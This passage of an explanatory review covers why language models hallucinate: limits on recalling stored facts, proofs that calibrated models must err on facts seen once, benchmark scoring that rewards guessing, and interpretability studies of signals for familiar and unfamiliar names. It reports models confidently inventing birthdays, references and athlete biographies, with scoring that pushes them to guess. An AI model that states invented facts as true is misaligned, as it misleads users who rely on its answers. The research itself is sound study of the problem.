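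Models may not yet use reasoning fully when recalling facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They conclude that without this instruction the models do not reason as well as they could about what they remember, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

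### How much of the problem is recall

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes either of two prompts, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. These definitions make recall look worse than encoding by construction. Suppose that the model passes each prompt or question with probability 0.9 for popular facts and 0.8 for rare ones, and that the results are independent. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of popular facts and 1 − 0.2² = 96% of rare facts count as encoded, but only 0.9⁴ = 66% of popular facts and 0.8⁴ = 41% of rare facts count as known. The gap between popular and rare facts is 3 points for encoding and 25 for recall, not far from the 5 and 21 points reported for Gemini 3 Pro, even though this example assumes that the model does as well on the questions about rare facts as on the passage prompts about them.

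A model that answers one question about a fact is more likely to answer the others, so the real distortion should be smaller. The rule also cannot explain every failure, because GPT-5 missed 17% of the facts it had encoded even when only the two unreversed questions counted. But the rates for popular and rare facts do not show that popularity affects recall much more than encoding. Comparing one passage prompt with one ordinary question would be a fairer test.

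The passage may also help a model guess. Its roughly 100 words on the subject could let a strong model infer a likely date or place without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that seemed hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of them, so the passages do not usually reveal the answers. But a larger model probably guesses better as well as storing more facts. Testing a model on passages about events after its training text ended would show how often it can pass by guessing.

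Reasoning recovered far more of the facts that passed the encoding test than of those that failed it, which is some evidence that the test detects stored facts. But the facts that passed may just have been easier in general.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found a similar pattern with a much smaller hint than a 100-word passage: the first letter of a word. They gave six models definitions of English and Chinese words and selected the words that a model failed to produce in 21 attempts. In English, the correct first letter raised the chance of producing the word by 50 percentage points compared with trying again, and a wrong letter lowered it. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" every time when the definition called for "unilateralism", but gave the right word in all 20 attempts once it was told that the word began with "u". A first letter rules out most other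 words, and the researchers cannot tell whether it helps a model retrieve the word or narrows its search for one that fits. The experiment also tested vocabulary, not facts about people and places.

The facts that Calderon and colleagues call rare are not especially obscure. They come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text, and from pages with at least 50 words of introduction. The researchers also dropped any fact for which a web search suggested more than one answer. Sun and colleagues set a harder test, with questions about scholars and papers from academic databases, and GPT-4 answered only 3.9% of those about the least popular ones. Newer models surely do better, but the finding that models have encoded nearly all the facts they are asked about applies only to Wikipedia. Better recall cannot help with a fact that a model never stored in training,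 and a model is more likely to fail to store a fact that appears in a single document.

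## Facts that appear only once in the training text, such as birthdays

Many people's birthdays appear in only one document, such as an obituary. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that, because of such facts, certain models must make things up at some minimum rate, even if every statement in the training text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. They also argued that the usual way of scoring models causes them to continue guessing after pretraining.

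"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model with about 600 billion parameters, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn. A model that had learned a common false date would probably have repeated it, so three different dates look more like guesses.

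### Why a birthday differs from a spelling rule

A model can recognise that "Greatings. How kan eye help?" is misspelled without having seen that sentence, because the same few spelling patterns recur throughout its training text. No such pattern links a person's name to their birthday. OpenAI's 2025 research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, illustrates the difference with pet photos. With enough labelled photos, a program can learn to distinguish cats from dogs, but it cannot learn to predict a pet's birthday from its photo.

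Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. Their main example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The statement 572 < 120,523 is systematic, like Krestnikov's mathematics problems, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

Some errors have neither of these causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contains the answer, but the model reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D.

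### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person whom no other document mentions. If we remove one document at random, there is a 2/10 chance that it gives a birthday found in none of the remaining nine. The removed document stands in for one the model has not read, so about 20% of new documents should give a birthday missing from the first ten.

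I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

sr = (questions answered exactly once in the training text) / N

N is the number of training examples, so the rate is a share of documents, not people. In the example, two of the four people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%.

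A model could get the birthdays of those two people right by memorising all ten documents. The singleton rate matters because it indicates how often people will ask about someone whose birthday was never in the text. More text may not lower this rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows.

### The minimum error rate

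Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 when the answer is a day and month. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one right answer, written in one way. It also assumes that each right answer is drawn at random from equally likely options, independently of the others, and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. "I don't know" never counts as an error.

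For a calibrated model (δ = 0) with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the corrections are 2/364 = 0.005 and 145.5/10,000 = 0.015, so the model must get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With a million examples, the second correction grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the bound gives no minimum. The paper's summary, that a base model should get at least 20% wrong, leaves out these corrections.

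Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the minimum. It memorises every answer in the text and, for other questions, guesses evenly among the options. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%.

The 2023 version of the bound does not work for birthdays. One of its corrections is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. Each birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so this correction is 300/364, or about 0.82, and the bound gives no minimum unless the singleton rate is above 82%. The bound suits facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

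### From judging answers to producing them

The proof relies on a link between producing valid answers and recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are questions with valid answers from the training distribution, and the other half are questions with wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It marks an answer as valid if it gives that answer a probability above 1/m, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

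error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − v/m − δ

where v is the largest number of valid answers to any question (2 for birthdays, the right date and "I don't know").

If the model misclassifies a wrong date as valid, it gives that date a fairly high probability and will sometimes output it. Errors also arise when the model marks the right date as an error and so gives it very little probability. Calibration then prevents the model from moving the missing probability to answers that already have high probability, so most of it goes to wrong dates.

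The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) explains why no training method can do well on birthdays that are missing from the text. A missing birthday had no influence on the finished model, so we can imagine picking the right date at random after training ends. On average, the model will misclassify half the items about that person, whichever dates it has marked as valid. If 20% of questions concern such people, the misclassification rate is about 10%, and doubling it gives the 20% in the bound.

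If a birthday was never in the training text, a probe cannot recover it, because nothing in the model's activations separates the right date from the other 364. The probe could at most detect that the model has not learned the date.

### Why abstaining escapes the bound

Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that hallucination is unavoidable, though their title, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, might suggest it. Their result applies to calibrated models. In general, a model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them.

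The 2025 bound needs only a weak form of this. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and how often they occur in the training distribution. The table shows three ways of handling unknown birthdays, assuming that these make up 20% of questions, that the model knows all the others and that nobody in the training text writes "I don't know".

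| Response to an unknown birthday | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always answers "1 January" | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0 | 20% |

The model that abstains makes no errors, but it is badly miscalibrated as a predictor of text because it predicts "I don't know" where the text would give a date. Subtracting its δ of 20% reduces the bound to zero. Miscalibration alone does not prevent errors, since the model that always answers "1 January" is also miscalibrated and still makes them.

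Pretraining pushes a model towards the first row. If δ were above zero, scaling the high probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so training would tend to make that change. Adding documents that say "I don't know" would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model would abstain about as often as the documents do and guess the rest of the time.

Later training can remove this pressure. In OpenAI's multiple-choice test of GPT-4, the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. The bound therefore explains why base models make up birthdays, but not why chat models still do.

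### Tests of the theory, and a case it does not cover

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item only from the one before. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of records that appeared exactly once by changing how often records were repeated. As this share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate because these models also became less calibrated.

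Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases only 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and in fine-tuned language models the reduction was significant in six of eight settings. The repetition makes a model more likely to state facts it has learned well. This helps when the prompt leaves open which facts to state, but the model still can't give the birthday of a particular person who was missing from the text.

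Invented references are harder to explain, because most books and articles appear in several places, such as publication lists and the references of later work, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often made up references, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal cases that a model had invented. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models storing facts less reliably than a database would. The many errors that Kandpal and colleagues found on questions with around ten relevant documents fit this explanation. The singleton rate is therefore a minimum for the error rate, which can be much higher.

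### Why guessing pays

Even if later training can teach a model to abstain, chat models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 1,000 unknown birthdays a model that guesses would score about 2.7 points on average, while a model that abstains would score none. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer with a factual error.

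A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

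The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for 75%, which is an error.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points when the penalty is 3, so it should answer. When the penalty is 9, it can expect 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point, so it should abstain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction that wrong answers carried no penalty. The table gives percentages.

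| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, though it gives over three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini does slightly better once both are told to guess, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison was due to abstaining rather than to having learned fewer facts.

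The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table shows the average score per question, first as plain accuracy and then under a stated rule equivalent to losing one point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
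| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

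These results show that accuracy scores discourage abstaining, but not how much those scores influence developers. Developers evidently have room to make different choices, since their models differ widely in how often they abstain even though the benchmarks are much the same. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports results on a cleaned set of 1,000 questions that Google drew from SimpleQA. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% of the time.

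### Accuracy and abstention in late 2026

Because of these differences, Epoch AI, a research group, changed its procedure in August 2026. It now tells models that a wrong answer carries no penalty and asks for their best guess. On average, the models it retested declined 15% of questions before the change and under 1% after it. The new scores better measure what models can recall, but they no longer reflect whether a model abstains when it would otherwise answer incorrectly.

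Google's own score for the same benchmark is F1, which gives some credit for abstaining. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this simplifies to 2c/(1 + a). An extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.6 would gain by guessing whenever it is more than 30% confident.

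*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that deters guessing more strongly. Its questions cover fields including business, law, health and software, and its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstentions leave it unchanged. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%.

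When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, it reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In spring 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. By December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

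The difference between 79 and 67 implies that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% that it declined or answered only in part. Of the questions it did not get right, it therefore answered more than half wrongly, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, so the model that answered the most questions correctly was not the one that abstained most reliably.

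A model can have a low hallucination rate without having learned much. LFM3-1.7B, which has only about 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. OpenAI makes a similar point: a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a Māori question, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 declined one percentage point fewer of the questions and answered those correctly, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20).

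Abstaining now also counts towards the company's overall ranking of models. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that ranking and avoiding hallucination 5%.

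## How a model tells a familiar name from an unknown one

A model can decline to answer questions about people it doesn't know only if something in its activations marks their names as unfamiliar. Researchers have found such a signal in several models and can read it before the model writes the first word of its answer. They have also changed the signal to make models decline questions about famous athletes and invent facts about people who do not exist.

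### Features for known and unknown names

A single activation often contributes to many unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. It computes a strength for every direction, sets the weak ones to zero, and adds up the rest to rebuild the original list. Training minimises

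loss = squared error of the rebuilt list + λ × number of directions used

where λ is the penalty for using one more direction. Researchers call each direction a feature and say that it fires when its strength is above zero. They work out what it represents from the texts on which it fires.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. This sorting is rough because a model can guess a fact correctly or fail to recall one it has stored.

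For each feature, the researchers then compared how often it fired at the last token of known and unknown names:

score = share of unknown names on which it fires − share of known names on which it fires

A feature that fired on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. To find a feature that worked for all four types of entity, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest. They found a feature for known names in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The table shows examples from the 2-billion-parameter model.

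| The known-name feature fires on | The unknown-name feature fires on |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

Unknown-name features fire on "Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". An odd spelling could explain the first case, but the other two names consist of ordinary words. The unknown-name features also fired more often than the known-name ones on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training text ended.

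### Making a model decline or invent

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined to answer some of them without any intervention. When the researchers added a large multiple of the unknown-name direction to its activations, it declined almost all of them, for all four types of entity. The same change made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

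Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average. In one example, though, the model had declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer when the feature was strengthened.

The added direction was about twice as long as the model's own activations, so these tests show what the feature can do when strongly amplified, which may differ from what it does normally. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers edited the model's parameters so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often. Strengthening the features had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

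The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to decline questions, yet their features also affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names and that chat training adapted it for refusing questions.

### Less attention to unknown names

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Each attention step has several parallel units, called heads. In Gemma 2, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads copy facts about the entity, such as a player's sport, from that token to the place where the answer begins.

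These later heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature at the end of a known name, the heads gave the name less weight and so carried less information from it to the answer. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. But if a model has stored nothing about a player, giving more weight to the name cannot supply a correct fact, and the model presumably falls back on what is typical of players.

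The features had less influence when the question was about the model's own knowledge. The 2-billion-parameter model leaned towards "Yes" when asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", or the same question about other unknown entities. Strengthening the known-name feature moved it slightly further towards "Yes".

### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads Claude to say it lacks the information to answer is active by default. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this group and Claude answers. Nothing suppresses the group for an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", so Claude declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the known-entity features anyway, Claude said quite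 consistently that Batkin plays chess.

This arrangement helps explain how a model can respond correctly to a name that never appeared in its training text. The model treats every name as unfamiliar until something it learned in training overrides that default, so it does not have to learn anything about the unseen name.

The mechanism fails when Claude recognises a name but does not know the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and Claude declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them enough. Claude declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

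Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, even for short prompts. In contrast to the Gemma 2 results, strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan.

### Models that recognise invented athletes as unfamiliar and describe them anyway

A model can have an internal signal that a name is unknown and still almost never decline to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four chat models from the Polish Bielik family with questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence", asked in Polish. The questions covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka trained probes on the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer.

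The table shows how well the probes separated famous athletes from invented ones, and for how many of the 42 famous athletes each model got all five answers right.

| Parameters | Probe AUROC | All correct, strict grading | All correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

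The strict grading is somewhat too harsh because it could fail answers that the length limit had cut off. By either standard, the smallest model rarely described the famous athletes correctly, although its activations separated them from invented ones almost perfectly. A common error was to identify an athlete correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship for Lewandowski.

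The four models declined twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, although two-thirds of those answers were about people who were obscure or did not exist. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but Gemma 4 12B still declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Brzezinka therefore attributes the near-absence of refusals in Bielik to its training. Benchmarks that reward guessing give developers little reason to train a model to decline.

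Brzezinka (2026) followed up in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* by changing the signal in Gemma 4 12B. He subtracted the average activations for obscure and invented athletes from those for famous ones, then added multiples of this difference at one layer while the model wrote. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Adding random vectors of the same length never produced a refusal and often made the output nonsensical.

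These effects may be somewhat overstated because the same athletes were used to find the direction and to test it. Factors other than familiarity also affect whether Gemma 4 declines. On a larger set of names, it declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time for cities. Brzezinka suggests the model is especially cautious about biographies.

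### Whether the signal rises with popularity

Comparing famous names with invented ones cannot show whether a model represents degrees of familiarity. For the follow-up, Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish entities in ten equal groups, from the least to the most viewed on Polish Wikipedia, and added 240 invented ones. He trained probes to separate the three most popular groups from the invented names, then checked whether the probes' scores for real names rose with page views. He measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

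In the models with extra training on Polish, the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. It was at most 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, which are multilingual but not focused on Polish. Size alone did not produce a strong correlation, since Qwen3's rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion.

The best evidence that training text matters comes from two models in the PLLuM family, whose developers continued training existing models on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in its Polish descendant, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its descendant. Architecture and size stayed the same within each pair. The low correlations for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 may mean that page views, which measure what Polish readers look up, are a poor guide to how often these people appeared in those models' training text. Both models could still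 find some names more familiar than others.

The probe also worked when the question was in English. On an earlier set of names, it kept 96% to 101% of its AUROC when Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the name unchanged. This suggests the signal comes mainly from the name. When Brzezinka also tested the probes on names excluded from their training data, the probes still transferred well in Bielik but less well in Gemma 4.

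### How frequency shapes representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often names appeared in the training text itself, using models whose training text is public. They studied 24 kinds of relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some relations, a single formula approximates how the model gets from one name to the other:

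o ≈ W s + b

Here, s stands for the activations at "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o for the final activations, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix W and the list of numbers b are the same for every musician. The researchers fitted W and b on eight examples, then used them to edit one musician's activations so that the model would name another musician's instrument. The share of edits that succeeded measures how well the formula captures the relation.

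This share correlated strongly (0.82) with how often, on average, the two names in a relation appeared together, and less strongly with how often either name appeared alone. In OLMo 7B, edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when the names had appeared together more than about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. The threshold did not depend on how far training had progressed, so a common enough relation could reach it early.

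A model can also answer correctly without such a simple representation. OLMo 7B gave the right constellation for a star 84% of the time after seeing five examples, even though stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average and edits succeeded for 44% of them. This fits the idea that a model can store a fact in a form that a particular tool can't find.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a program on OLMo to estimate how often a name occurred in the training text, based partly on how well the formula worked for that name. When they applied the program to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based only on the model's probabilities and accuracy. Some estimates were far off, such as 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes when the true number was 2,817.

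Activations therefore contain a rough record of how often a name appeared in the model's training data. This makes it plausible that repeated exposure produces the familiarity signal, but Merullo and colleagues did not study the features for known and unknown names, so they did not show that those features measure frequency.

### Obscure names and invented ones

If the signal represented existence, it would separate obscure real people from invented ones as clearly as it separates famous people from invented ones. In the Bielik models it did not. Besides the probes, Brzezinka used measures that need no labels and depend on how widely activity is spread over a layer's neurons. With aᵢ as the activation of neuron i, one of them is

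pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

effective number of active neurons = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

Four equally active neurons give 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4, and a single active neuron gives 1. The better of two such measures separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. The AUROC for separating obscure from invented names was only 0.65 to 0.82 across all four subjects. Even these figures overstate the signal, because Brzezinka reported the best layer for each model. When he shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes and again picked the best layer, the average AUROC was about 0.65, so the lowest scores may reflect no difference.

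Probes trained with labels did better, scoring 0.82 to 0.91 at telling obscure athletes from invented ones. In the follow-up, probes separated real names at every level of popularity from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 in the largest model of each family. But a classifier that used only the letters in a name reached 0.79, so the probes may partly detect whether a name looks natural. That would also explain why they worked in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 even though their scores there hardly rose with popularity.

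Models' answers are further evidence of this. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The table shows the percentage of questions about invented terms that each of four models, out of the 23 tested, answered instead of abstaining.

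| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4 | 41.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash seldom said that a made-up term existed when asked directly, but it explained what such terms meant 42% of the time. A question about a term's meaning presupposes that the term exists, which pushes the model towards an answer. Llama 3.1 8B's figures are low partly because it declines to answer more often, even about real terms.

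Jung and Gonen also asked about real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the same collection. Across models and types of question, abstention rates for these rare concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for invented concepts, compared with only 0.31 for common concepts. A name that a model has seen only a handful of times is apparently almost as unfamiliar to it as an invented one.

A name can also be familiar even though the thing it names doesn't exist. Sutradhar and Roger tested models on famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, and the models rarely judged them to be real.

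A signal read at the name cannot represent whether the claim that follows is true. In "Michael Jordan played basketball" and "Michael Jordan played chess", the activations at "Jordan" are identical because the words up to that point are the same. The known-name feature therefore fires equally strongly at the name in the true sentence and the false one.

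## Why errors about famous people are hard to detect inside the model

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but text about him often mentions Chicago, where he spent much of his career. If a model answers that he was born in Chicago, a signal for unfamiliar names cannot detect the error, because his name is familiar to the model. The wrong answer also comes from a link between Obama and Chicago that helps the model answer other questions correctly. If a true answer and a false one use the same link, the activations behind them may be very similar.

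### Wrong answers that appear often with the subject

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, define co-occurrence bias as a model's tendency to prefer a word that often appears with the subject over the right answer. They tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and three smaller models trained on the same public text. They turned 41 kinds of facts into unfinished sentences, then counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and each possible answer. The table shows three of GPT-J's errors, with the document counts in brackets.

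| Sentence | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

Co-occurrence is often a good guide to the right answer. When Kang and Choi limited the choice to answers of the right kind, always picking the one that appeared most often with the subject got about 60% of the facts right, and GPT-J did no better.

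In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The figure was 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject, but almost any wrong answer would appear more often than that. Better evidence of the bias is that GPT-J's wrong answers in these cases appeared, on average, in about 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, compared with 1% for the right answers.

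Larger models made fewer errors, but their accuracy still depended on co-occurrence. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use GPT-J's training text in place of those models' own. They also tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning models without the facts whose subject and answer appear together most often. The models learned more of the rare facts in the fine-tuning set but did no better on rare facts outside it.

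### Blocking the model's view of the name

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) looks inside two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to see how they arrive at wrong answers, which document counts cannot show. It relies on Geva and co-authors' 2023 account of recall. In that account, when a model correctly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", early layers gather information about Obama at the tokens of his name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last token of the prompt, and upper layers pick out "Honolulu" as the next word.

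To find out whether wrong answers use the same route, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the name, so that the later words of the prompt received no information about the person. They then measured how much the model's probabilities changed. Let P be the probabilities before the block, Q the probabilities after it and M the average of the two. The measure, called Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

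JS = ½ Σₐ P(a) ln [P(a) / M(a)] + ½ Σₐ Q(a) ln [Q(a) / M(a)]

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and blocking the name leaves the model with a probability of 0.5 for each. If the first answer had a probability of 0.9 before the block, the divergence is 0.10. If it had a probability of 0.55, the divergence is about 0.001, because the name had barely changed the probability.

The researchers collected 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database. They asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth with prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly. The researchers used the average divergence for these correct answers as the threshold for sorting the errors. The 1,406 errors above it are associated errors, which depend heavily on the person's name. The other 7,381 are unassociated errors, in which the model gives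 a plausible answer for the type of question without drawing much on the person.

The Chicago answer is therefore only an illustration, since none of the questions asked for a place of birth. (The illustration contains a mistake of its own. The paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as the true counterpart, but Obama taught law there and studied elsewhere.)

### How much depends on the threshold

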